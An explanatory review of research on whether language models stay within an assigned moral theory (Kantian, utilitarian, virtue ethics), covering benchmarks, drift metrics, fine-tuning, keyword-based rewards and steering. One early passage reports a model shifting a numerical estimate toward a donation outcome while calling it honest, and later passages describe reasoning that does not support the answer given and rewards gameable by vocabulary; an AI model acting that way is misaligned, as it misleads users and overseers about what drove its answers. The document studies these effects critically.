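# Fine-tuning, activation steering and self-critique for keeping language models within an assigned moral framework

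## What default-value leakage is and how it is measured

Large language models can answer a moral question from the standpoint of a theory that the user names, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. Such a reply is a framework-conditioned answer. Models also have default values, which they express when nobody asks for a theory. Leakage happens when those default values shape the reasons or the verdict of a framework-conditioned answer, so that a user who asked for a Kantian answer gets the model's usual opinion in Kantian terms.

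The request can be very explicit. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains models to argue about ethics, gives the model a dilemma and its competing values, and instructs it to act as a scholar who specialises in one framework and resolve the dilemma "strictly" within that framework. After that instruction, a Kantian answer that appeals to total welfare can't be excused as a loose interpretation of the question.

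Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, use almost the same term more broadly, to mean cases where a model's values influence its answer against the user's explicit or implied wishes. They asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Then they reversed the rule and compared the estimates. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would trigger the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly calling its estimate honest. The researchers didn't ask for a moral theory in these tests. A welfare argument in reply to a Kantian request would fit their definition, but the experiments don't show how often that happens.

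### Three theories and one lie

Kantian deontology judges an act by its maxim, the principle behind it. The test is whether the person acting could consistently will everyone to act on that maxim. Kant thought this was equivalent to a rule to treat people always as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The definition that Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave their philosophers in *MoReBench* also includes a duty to promote other people's happiness. A Kantian answer may therefore mention happiness, but it may not let a sum of happiness decide whether a maxim passes the test.

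For an act utilitarian, the right action is the one with the best net effect on welfare, counting each person's welfare equally. To find it, the act utilitarian lists the available actions and estimates what each would do to everyone affected. "Do not lie" is at most a useful rule of thumb.

Someone applying virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character and asks what an honest, brave and compassionate person would do. Answering takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation, and often means finding a middle course, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. This reliance on judgment makes leakage harder to spot, because a model reasoning within virtue ethics can legitimately consider both compassion and outcomes.

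Lying is a good test case because the theories disagree about it. In an old example, a friend is hiding in your house, and a man who means to kill him asks where he is. A lie would save the friend. Suppose a model would recommend the lie when given no theory to follow, but the user has asked it to answer as a Kantian.

A faithful answer starts from the maxim "I will lie whenever a lie would prevent a harm." If everyone acted on it, nobody would believe what people say in such situations and the lie would stop working, so the maxim defeats itself. The lie also uses the man's reason as a tool, because it steers his choice with a falsehood. The conclusion is that you may not lie, though you may stay silent, shut the door or call the police. A faithful answer keeps this verdict even though the friend might still die. Kant himself took this strict position in a 1797 essay.

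A model can use the assigned framework's vocabulary and still reason from its default values. For example, it might write that you have a duty to protect innocent life, that this duty outweighs truthfulness because a death is much worse than a deception, and that respect for your friend's dignity requires the lie. This answer mentions duty, respect and dignity, but it justifies the lie by comparing harms, which is utilitarian reasoning.

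Leakage can also occur in the last line of a response. The model examines the maxim properly and concludes that it could not become a universal law, but then adds that a lie would be understandable in such an extreme case and that the friend's safety should come first. This verdict reflects the model's default values and does not follow from its Kantian reasoning.

The verdict alone is weak evidence of whether a model has leaked, because Kantians disagree about this very case. Christine Korsgaard argued in "The Right to Lie" (1986) that the universal-law test permits lying to the murderer. He assumes that nobody knows he is a murderer, so the lie would still work even if everyone told it. (She thought that the rule about treating people as ends still forbids it.) A model that used her argument to justify the lie would not have leaked. Different theories also often reach the same verdict for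 different reasons. Borrowing money on a false promise, from a lender whom the loss would ruin, is wrong for the Kantian and the utilitarian, and surely by the model's default values as well. A leaking answer to that case would still get the verdict right, so evaluators have to look for leakage in the reasons. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) scores answers on this basis, giving credit for applying the framework but none for naming it, following rules in general or agreeing with the framework's verdict.

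A model's written reasons may not show what determined its answer. In the giraffe estimates, the model wrote that something had not influenced its answer, but the matched prompts showed that it had. The same technique could test whether a model applies a moral theory. For example, the prompt could be changed so that the lie only spares the friend an awkward conversation. If the model no longer permits the lie once the danger is removed, the danger determined its original answer, even if that answer cited maxims.

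A milder lie produced something close to the first kind of leak in a real model. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a mother with late-stage dementia who asks each morning for her dead husband, and a child who tells her that he is at the shops. The prompt stressed that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, whatever the emotional outcome. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, replied that the lie could be a justifiable act of compassion and that whether it was right depended on motives and consequences. But the paper's prompts hint at a theory without naming it, and they end by asking whether the act is morally correct. The model was therefore free to reject the duty, so the reply illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence of leakage.

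To measure consistency, Nokhiz and colleagues wrote three differently worded prompts for each pairing of scenario and theory, translated the replies into formal logic, and counted the pairs of replies that conflicted. For the dementia case under duty-framed prompts, 78% of pairs conflicted (seven of nine, across three small models). The average over all four scenarios was 25% for deontology and 22% for utilitarianism. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one worked example, one reply bases its verdict on motives and consequences and another on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm, which is hardly a flat contradiction. More importantly, consistency does not measure leakage, because a model that gave welfare reasons to every Kantian prompt would be perfectly consistent and would leak every time.

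### Where an intervention can act

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that turn a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the weights to predict large amounts of text, then train them further so that the model behaves as an assistant. The proposals for preventing leakage act at different points in this process.

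Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. The trainer supplies prompts with the answers that the model should have given, here dilemmas with good Kantian analyses. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

so that each token of the supplied answer becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

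Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The trainer can therefore directly contrast the faithful answer about the murderer with the one that weighs harms in Kantian language.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, such as one trained to predict human preferences. If Kantian vocabulary alone is enough for a high score, the model learns only to use that vocabulary.

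The effects of any of this training last beyond the conversation in which a user asked for Kantian reasoning. The training can therefore affect the model's own values, meaning the dispositions that guide its behaviour when it isn't applying an assigned framework, including its safety behaviour.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and edits the computation while it runs. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at every layer each token has its own list of numbers, the activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, the list is 8,192 numbers long, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. To build a steering vector, a researcher collects activations at one layer for two contrasting sets of texts, say Kantian and neutral answers, and subtracts one average from the other. What remains is a direction in that space. As the model generates its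 answer, the researcher adds the direction to the activations at the chosen layer $\ell$. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, write the step as

$$h'^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v,$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the original activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can use it only on models whose weights are public.

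Another approach is to change the prompt and leave the model as it is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for making models represent differing human views, call this the lightest intervention, because the target can change from one request to the next without retraining. A stronger instruction might define the theory, rule out other considerations or include an example answer. Self-critique adds a second step after the model writes a draft. In a new prompt, the model receives the draft and the framework's standard, and is asked to identify where the draft breaks that standard. It then revises the draft to address its critique, and can repeat the process on the revision. For the murderer at the door, a useful critique would identify the sentence that treats a death as worse than a deception and question whether it belongs in a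 Kantian argument.

### Scores by theory

All of these methods need a measure of fidelity, meaning how well an answer applies the requested framework's own standard. The closest measure for ethical theories is MoReBench-Theory, the smaller of the two test sets in *MoReBench*. It has 150 scenarios, thirty for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, Scanlonian contractualism and Gauthierian contractarianism. Scanlonian contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it, while Gauthierian contractarianism holds that the right rules are those that rational, self-interested bargainers would accept. The prompt names the theory and defines it in a full paragraph, so the answers are framework-conditioned in the strict sense.

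For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least twenty criteria, reasoning only from the assigned theory. Every criterion has a weight between −3, for a critical fault, and +3, for something no good answer can lack. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then decides yes or no for each one. As Chiu and colleagues describe it, the score runs from 0, for an answer that commits every listed fault and has none of the merits, to 100 for the reverse. That amounts to

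$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, c_j}{\sum_j |p_j|},$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer shows the merit or avoids the fault and 0 otherwise. With weights of +3, +2 and −3, an answer that has the first merit, lacks the second and avoids the fault scores 75. Three of those eight points come from something that the answer did not do.

The final answers of fourteen models from 2025 scored as follows.

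| Theory | GPT-5-high | Claude Opus 4.1 | Mean of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 81.3 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 80.7 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Virtue ethics | 76.2 | 63.6 | 73.5 |
| Contractualism | 78.9 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| Contractarianism | 78.3 | 55.6 | 68.8 |
| Overall | 79.1 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5-high scores nearly the same across the theories. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scores almost eighteen points lower on contractarianism than on Kantian deontology. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models may do best at Kantian and utilitarian reasoning because it is so common in the academic literature, or as a side effect of how developers train them.

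The gap between the two models is harder to interpret, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. GPT-5-high averaged 4,200 characters and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 2,824. Correcting for length reverses the order, with Claude at 22.9 and GPT-5-high at 18.8. Length is a less obvious explanation for the spread within Claude's scores, but a missed criterion still doesn't show why the model missed it. The model may not know Gauthier's theory well, it may have answered too briefly, or its default values may have displaced the bargaining argument, and only the last is leakage.

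*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) challenges the rubrics themselves. The instructions for the rubric writers say that a criterion should be something most good answers would contain and should not belong to just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the 500 public cases of the main test set against these instructions, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review its proposed rewrites. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The mean score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

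This is a serious problem for the absolute scores, though the new rubrics have problems too. Language models wrote and approved them, and they barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 89.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Zhu and Lazar also rewrote only the rubrics for the main set, which are meant to favour no theory, and left the theory rubrics unchanged. The theory rubrics came with the same generality instruction, so they may well have the same fault. It would be especially damaging there, because a faithful Kantian answer that took Korsgaard's route to a conclusion, for example, would lose points under a criterion that fits only a different Kantian route, and the lost points would look like lost fidelity.

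The same study reports scores for newer models, again only on the main set. Under the original rubrics, GPT-5.4 scored 70.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 73.0. These scores don't measure how well the models keep to an assigned theory, and the theory scores in the table are for an older generation of models.

### Drift between reasoning steps

A rubric treats the answer as a whole. Huang and colleagues looked at how the moral reasoning moves from one step to the next. They had models reason in four steps, and a scoring model divided 100 points among the five MoReBench theories at each step. The theory with the most points is the dominant one, $f_t$ at step $t$. The framework drift rate is the share of transitions at which it changes:

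$$\text{FDR} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \mathbf{1}(f_t \neq f_{t+1}),$$

with $n = 4$ steps, and with the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equal to 1 at a change and 0 otherwise. A chain that goes Kantian, Kantian, utilitarian, Kantian has two changes in three transitions and a rate of 0.67.

Over about 1,200 scenarios per model the average was 0.554 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.567 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.577 for GPT-5. Only about one chain in six kept the same dominant theory throughout. It would be easy to cite this as proof that models cannot stick to a framework. But these prompts assigned no framework. The researchers had deliberately kept words such as "duty" and "consequences" out of the instructions, to see which theories the models would bring in by themselves. What they measured is the default, and it turns out to be a mixture, with utilitarian reasoning strongest at the third step in all three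 models. (A default that training has narrowed to one perspective is a different phenomenon, default collapse.)

In a separate experiment in the same paper, six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, were told to judge 100 scenarios under each of the five theories in turn. Drift fell to 0.064 with step-by-step prompts and 0.078 with free-form ones, and the instructed theory was dominant in about 96% of responses. So a plain instruction was enough to keep models from openly switching between theories in most responses.

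Default values could still have leaked. In the main run, the leading theory at a step typically held only about 35 of the 100 points, so most of the reasoning could have drawn on other theories. The drift rate also doesn't detect a verdict that departs from the reasons given for it, so the answer about the murderer that turns soft in its last line could have a drift rate of zero.

The one visible drawback of assigning frameworks was a drop in accuracy, from 60.8% to 53.4% with step-by-step prompts. Accuracy here means agreement with the benchmarks' labels for everyday moral judgements. It is a poor measure of fidelity to a framework, because a faithful Kantian or contractarian ought to disagree with some of those labels.

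### Movement and fidelity

An instruction, a vector or a round of training may change a model's answers a great deal without bringing them any nearer to the requested theory. Wu and Bodhwani express the difference in a formula for cases where the target is a group of people whose opinions are on record:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g).$$

$P_0$ is the distribution of the model's answers without any instruction, $P_{s=g}$ is the distribution when it is instructed to answer as group $g$, and $P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers the group's members gave. $D$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. A positive $\Delta_g$ means the instruction brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

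Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey put the murderer case to a group of Kantians, and that 10% would lie, 80% would refuse to answer and 10% would tell the truth. By default, a model lies in 80% of its answers, refuses in 20% and never tells the truth. When told to answer as a Kantian, it lies in 10%, refuses in 10% and tells the truth in 80%, which caricatures Kantians as obliged to reveal where the friend is hiding. If $D$ is the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match the other, the instruction moved the model by 0.8, a large shift. But the model's distance from the Kantians is 0.7 both before and after the instruction, so $\Delta_g$ is zero.

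For moral theories the formula works only as a guide, because a poll of Kantians can't settle what Kantianism requires. Wu and Bodhwani note that when the condition is a role or a value, fidelity needs a different kind of evidence. In practice this evidence comes from expert rubrics, which have the faults described above. One can still use the subtraction by scoring the model's default answer and its framework-conditioned answer against the same Kantian rubric and taking the difference. This gain is more informative than the second score alone, since a default answer to many dilemmas will already satisfy a good part of any sensible rubric. The gain could still come from more moral talk of every kind, which one can check by scoring the same answer for a rival theory as well.

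## The case for training on framework-specific reasoning

A language model sees a great deal of moral philosophy in pretraining, so it can usually explain Kant's theory, but it has had much less practice applying it to reach a conclusion. Assistant training favours advice that people like, which tends to weigh harms and soften hard conclusions. The case for fine-tuning rests on the view that leakage is a habit of this kind, and that a model will reason faithfully within a theory once it has practised that theory's reasoning.

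Training can correct the specific part of an answer that goes wrong, such as the softened last line in the case of the murderer at the door. It changes the habit behind the error, which an instruction has to overcome in every new conversation.

This training might also require few examples. According to a hypothesis called the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model to imitate many characters and points of view, and later training mostly selects among them. If a Kantian is already one of those characters, a few hundred examples could be enough to select it.

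### Rewarding a theory's choices

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to train a whole theory into a model. They used 680 dilemmas from an earlier dataset, all of them ones on which human annotators had disagreed about the better action. Each dilemma offers two actions, A and B. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. This produced 2,040 reasoning traces, and each chosen action became that theory's label for the dilemma.

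In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, while the labels for the other two theories are not to. In another, an armed abuser is threatening to kill his victim and ignores a police officer's commands, and the label for all three theories is to shoot. The labels differed on only 171 of the 680 dilemmas, so An and Du used just those, with 119 for training and 50 for testing.

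The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on traces from all three theories taught it to write out its reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning followed, in a separate run for each theory. The model earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list of the theory's keywords, up to 2 points. The *MoralReason* project page gives utility, duty and virtue as examples of the concepts this part of the reward encourages.

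The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers to the same prompt (four in this case) and compares them with each other. In its standard form, an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_4)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

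An and Du capped the keyword reward so that a wrong choice could not outscore a right one through vocabulary. The wrong action with every keyword bonus earns 1 point, and the right action with no keywords earns 3. But the reward doesn't check the reasoning behind the choice. An answer that picks the deontologist's action because it minimises harm earns the full 5 points if it mentions duty often enough, while a careful argument from the maxim that uses only two listed words earns 3.6.

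Comparing answers within each group makes this worse. Once the model has learned which action to choose, all four answers will often give the correct verdict, so their rewards differ only in the keyword count. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, a couple of extra keywords can then affect the model's update as much as a correct verdict did earlier in training.

On the 50 unseen dilemmas, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 in the utilitarian run. In the deontological run, the score for deontology rose from 0.207 to a peak of 0.657 halfway through training, then fell. In the virtue run, the score for virtue ethics never rose above its starting value of 0.586. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, which left training little to add. That can't be the whole explanation, since 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement and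 training lowered the score. They also reported each run's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which inflates the two gains.

### How large the gains are

The gains look enormous partly because of the way An and Du calculate the score. For each theory $f$ they first compute a raw score $s^f$. When the theory endorses one action per dilemma, as it almost always does here, this is just the share of dilemmas in which the model sides with the theory. They then pass the raw scores through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

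$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{\exp(s^f/\tau)}{\sum_{f'} \exp(s^{f'}/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the formula exaggerates differences, with lower values exaggerating more. An and Du don't report its value. (They do report a temperature of 0.1 for evaluation, but that setting controls how randomly the model picks its words.) Their results still put a limit on it. Dividing one theory's score by another's cancels the denominator, which gives

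$$s^f - s^g = \tau \ln\frac{\tilde{s}^f}{\tilde{s}^g}.$$

For the utilitarian run, $\ln(0.964/0.014)$ is about 4.23. Raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can't differ by more than 1, and $\tau$ is at most about 0.24.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a model sides with virtue ethics in 60% of dilemmas and with each of the other theories in 50%. The softmax turns these into 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, almost exactly what An and Du report for the untrained model. What they call a strong bias towards virtue ethics could therefore be a difference of five dilemmas out of 50. The same conversion works for the trained models.

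| Comparison | Reported scores | Raw lead if τ = 0.1 | Largest possible raw lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: virtue ethics over utilitarianism | 0.586 and 0.207 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Utilitarian run: utilitarianism over deontology | 0.964 and 0.014 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Deontological run: deontology over utilitarianism | 0.657 and 0.265 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The utilitarian run clearly changed the model's choices, but the deontological result is much weaker than it looks. After deontological training, the model's choices matched deontology at most 21 percentage points more often than they matched utilitarianism. If $\tau$ was 0.1, that difference was four or five dilemmas.

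Even the utilitarian result might not reflect utilitarian reasoning, because the model could have learned from the labels to favor option B. Claude's utilitarian choice was B in 41.3% of the 680 dilemmas, against 25.1% for its deontological choice. That difference of 110 dilemmas must come entirely from the 171 on which the theories split. Across those 171, a model that ignored the dilemma and always answered B would therefore side with utilitarianism 64 percentage points more often than with deontology and, by the same arithmetic, 52 points more often than with virtue ethics. If $\tau$ were 0.15, this model would get a utilitarian score of about 0.96, the same as the trained model's.

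In the examples that An and Du print, option B is also the more drastic one: killing the soldier, shooting the abuser, helping a parent to die. The model might therefore have learned to choose drastic actions or the letter B, though the examples don't show that it learned either. Researchers could check whether it favors the letter by reversing the order of the options, and whether it favors drastic action by using dilemmas in which a utilitarian should hold back.

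### The same refusal for different reasons

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training on cases where the theories agree about what to do. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and taught it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They then used constitutional AI, in which one model drafts an answer, another criticises and rewrites it according to a written list of principles (the constitution), and the rewritten answer becomes training data for supervised fine-tuning.

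The researchers wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Three set out consequentialism (which includes utilitarianism), deontology and Aristotelian virtue ethics. The fourth, called Subordinate, describes an assistant that leaves all ultimate goals to humans. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 samples, half ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten answers to harmful requests.

In one such request, the user asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All four constitutions produce a refusal. The consequentialist version is based on the colleague's distress and the loss of trust in the team, and the deontological version on the principle that ruining someone's reputation is wrong whatever the circumstances, because every person has a dignity that others must respect. Since the verdict is the same, any difference that emerges between models trained on answers like these must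 come from the reasons.

To see whether they differed, Del Pinal and colleagues gave each model 360 statements of moral belief and asked whether it would say each one. A hundred statements tested for each of the three theories, and the other 60 tested for deference to authority. For roughly half the statements, the reply that fitted the theory was a rejection. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply agreed with the theory, disagreed or was ambiguous. Nothing in the training data resembled these questions. The researchers trained broad models on many kinds of harmful request, and narrow models on requests involving only harassment or only illegal acts. The table gives the percentage of replies that agreed with each theory.

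| Model | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constitutional training | 61 | 63 | 93 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82 | 13 | 72 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84 | 32 | 76 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75 | 56 | 86 |
| Deontological, broad | 16 | 63 | 80 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35 | 96 | 89 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60 | 94 | 96 |
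| Virtue, broad | 59 | 69 | 90 |
| Virtue, harassment only | 47 | 65 | 95 |
| Virtue, illegal acts only | 69 | 60 | 91 |

All of these models refused far more harmful requests than the original did, but their beliefs moved in opposite directions. Broad consequentialist training raised agreement with utilitarianism from 61% to 82% and cut agreement with deontology from 63% to 13%. Broad deontological training cut agreement with utilitarianism to 16%. If every constitution had simply produced the same "good assistant", the models' beliefs should have moved in the same direction. The prompts, the number of samples and the model that rewrote the answers were the same in both cases, which leaves the constitution as the explanation.

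The design also measures specificity, which is how much more an intervention promotes its own framework than an intervention built the same way for a rival framework does. Agreement with utilitarianism was 66 points higher after broad consequentialist training than after broad deontological training. The gap was 49 points for the models trained on harassment and only 15 for those trained on illegal acts. For deontology, the corresponding gaps were 50, 64 and 38 points. The framework-specific effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on which requests the trainer uses.

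Some of the details are puzzling. Broad deontological training mainly taught the model to reject utilitarianism, raising explicit disagreement from 32% to 69%, and did not raise agreement with deontology. Training on harassment alone, which was meant to be the harder test, raised agreement with deontology to 96%. The results for virtue ethics are again weak. The model agreed with 93% of it before training began, and after training on illegal acts the deontological model agreed with virtue ethics more often than the virtue model did.

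Agreeing with statements is also easier than applying a theory. A model that had only learned the phrase "regardless of the consequences" would agree with many deontological statements. A few of the printed replies show more than that. The consequentialist model trained on harassment judged a rival theory's principle by a consequentialist standard when it replied that whether some duties always hold depends on whether keeping them leads to the best outcome for everyone. But nobody scored these models' reasoning about a dilemma against expert-written rubrics, as *MoReBench* does for five theories. An and Du didn't run that test either, so neither study measures fidelity directly.

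### Replacing the default or switching on request

Someone who wants to see how a Kantian and a utilitarian would each handle the same problem needs a model that can switch between them. An and Du's test doesn't measure this, because the prompt names no theory and only tells the model to consider the situation carefully and choose the most appropriate action. They left out all framework-related words on purpose, to find out which preferences training had put into the weights. Their gains are therefore changes in the model's default values, and aren't evidence about how it answers when given a framework. The same is true of the persona test, which prompts each model for its own answer.

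Replacing the default could even make leakage worse. If a user asked An and Du's utilitarian model for a Kantian answer, its new default could leak into the reply, as the old one might have. Training also rewarded the model for choosing against deontology wherever the two theories conflict, and may have changed the model's own values. Nobody has tested this. A better experiment would train one model on all three theories, naming the theory in each prompt, and test it with each theory named and with none. The experiment would succeed if a theory's score rose only when the prompt asked for that theory, and answers to prompts that named no theory stayed the same. An and Du's 2,040 traces would be enough to try it.

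Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a model to switch between values and social groups instead of ethical theories. In one of their datasets, Value Kaleidoscope, the model is given a situation and a value, right or duty, and must say whether that consideration supports the action, opposes it or does neither. In the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person to save several, minimising harm supports pulling the lever and autonomy opposes it. The same weights have to produce both answers, so the model can't succeed by adopting a new default. In the other dataset, OpinionQA, the model is given an American social group and must pick that group's most common answer to a survey question.

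Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of training on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on situations neither model saw in training.

| Training | Values, Llama | Values, Qwen | Opinions, Llama | Opinions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt to reason step by step) | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Correct answers only | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
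| Reasons written by people, then answer | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| Reasons written by GPT-4.1 Mini, then answer | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Every kind of training greatly improved in-context steerability, the ability to adopt a perspective when the prompt names it. With reinforcement learning, both small models beat GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model that scored 76.5 on values and 66.3 on opinions without this training. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to switch perspectives. But the task is easier than reasoning within an ethical theory, because the model only has to say which way one consideration points. It never has to decide what a Kantian should do when two duties seem to conflict. The method also needs many labelled examples, and for ethical theories someone would have to write them.

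A developer could also switch between frameworks using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. One model could have a Kantian adapter and a utilitarian adapter, and load whichever the user asks for. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, recommend adapters for this reason, after comparing LoRA with other ways of changing a model's moral judgements. They used GPT-4 to write over 1,200 edits, grouped under deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics (which centres on relationships and people's needs). Each edit replaces a common judgement with an unusual one, such as that cheating in an exam shows creativity rather than dishonesty.

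LoRA installed every edit in GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. The new judgement held 86% of the time when the researchers reworded the action, and 93% of the time when they reworded the verb. With fine-tuning of a single layer, those figures were only 16% and 18%. ROME, a technique that rewrites one stored association in the weights, installed nearly every edit, but its edits held for only 27% of reworded actions. LoRA's advantage matters because a moral judgement is not much use if it disappears when "cheating in an exam" becomes "academic dishonesty".

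But the edits don't bring the model closer to any theory. No deontologist thinks that cheating is admirable because it is creative, and Ripa and Davies chose counterintuitive judgements to make the task hard. Their experiment shows that an adapter can hold a new moral association, but not that a Kantian adapter would reason well. Swapping adapters also works only for theories that someone has already trained one on, so a Kantian adapter doesn't help a user who asks for Scanlon's contractualism.

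### Whether practising the reasoning helps

The case for training on a theory's reasoning is that models improve by practising it, but the results of Zhang and colleagues only partly support this. Training on short justifications written by people beat training on the answers alone by 1.6 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen. Training on longer justifications by GPT-4.1 Mini did worse than answers alone in all four comparisons. The researchers suspect that length is the cause, because supervised fine-tuning trains on every token, and a justification of 100 to 200 tokens leaves the few answer tokens with little influence. The human justifications ran to only 20 to 40 tokens. If they are right, a trainer with long Kantian analyses should give extra weight to the conclusion.

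Reinforcement learning did best. The model wrote its own reasoning and earned 1 point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. Because the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the reasoning often failed to point to the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the written reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without telling it which perspective the model had adopted, and asked it to work out the answer. Claude's answer matched that of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning in 77.3% of cases on values and 70.3% on opinions. It matched the version trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's justifications in 89.6% and 94.6% of cases, respectively.

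Zhang and colleagues attribute this to open-mindedness, because the reasoning often covers several points of view before settling on one. That explanation fits the 20 mismatched cases they read closely, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants fidelity. In their trolley example, the model's reasoning includes the point that the person on the track never agreed to die and ends with the conclusion that autonomy supports pulling the lever "with some reservations". The model then gives the opposite answer. That answer is correct, so training would have rewarded it. A Kantian model trained this way could learn to give the right verdicts while its reasoning still supported different ones.

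Fine-tuning can also change a model's moral judgements when the training data contains no reasoning. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) had a model rate 594 statements from 1 to 6. The statements covered the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then trained a separate adapter for each value to give the lowest rating to every statement about that value and keep the model's original ratings for the rest. On new statements, ratings for the chosen value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points across three models, while ratings for the other values moved by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

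The change carried over to a different task. Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They measured how far each model's probabilities shifted towards the verdict expected from someone who cares less about the chosen value. The average shift was 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. Preference training and activation steering based on the same statements did much worse, with average shifts between −3.6 and 1.2 points.

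Conformity was the exception, because its ratings fell as intended but verdicts on the Reddit posts didn't shift to match in any of the three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that their conformity statements were mostly about following rules and showing restraint. When they rewrote the statements to describe active choices, the results improved by 5 to 7 points in every model. Rewriting statements about other values to describe restraint had the opposite effect. For universalism (concern for all people and for nature), the shift in Qwen3 8B went from 14.6 points in the intended direction to 11.8 points in the wrong one.

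This could be a problem for Kantian training, since Kantian ethics consists largely of prohibitions. But the deontological constitution of Del Pinal and colleagues also contains many prohibitions, and their models learned from it readily. The difference may be that a bare rating of a rule gives the model little information about when the rule matters, while a written reason connects the rule to a case. If so, practising the reasoning helps, at least for theories built on constraints. No experiment has compared ratings and reasons for the same theory.

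### Who writes the training data

Hardly anyone can afford to have philosophers write thousands of Kantian analyses, so researchers have another language model write them. If that model's own default values influence the analyses, fine-tuning will teach those values as if they were Kant's.

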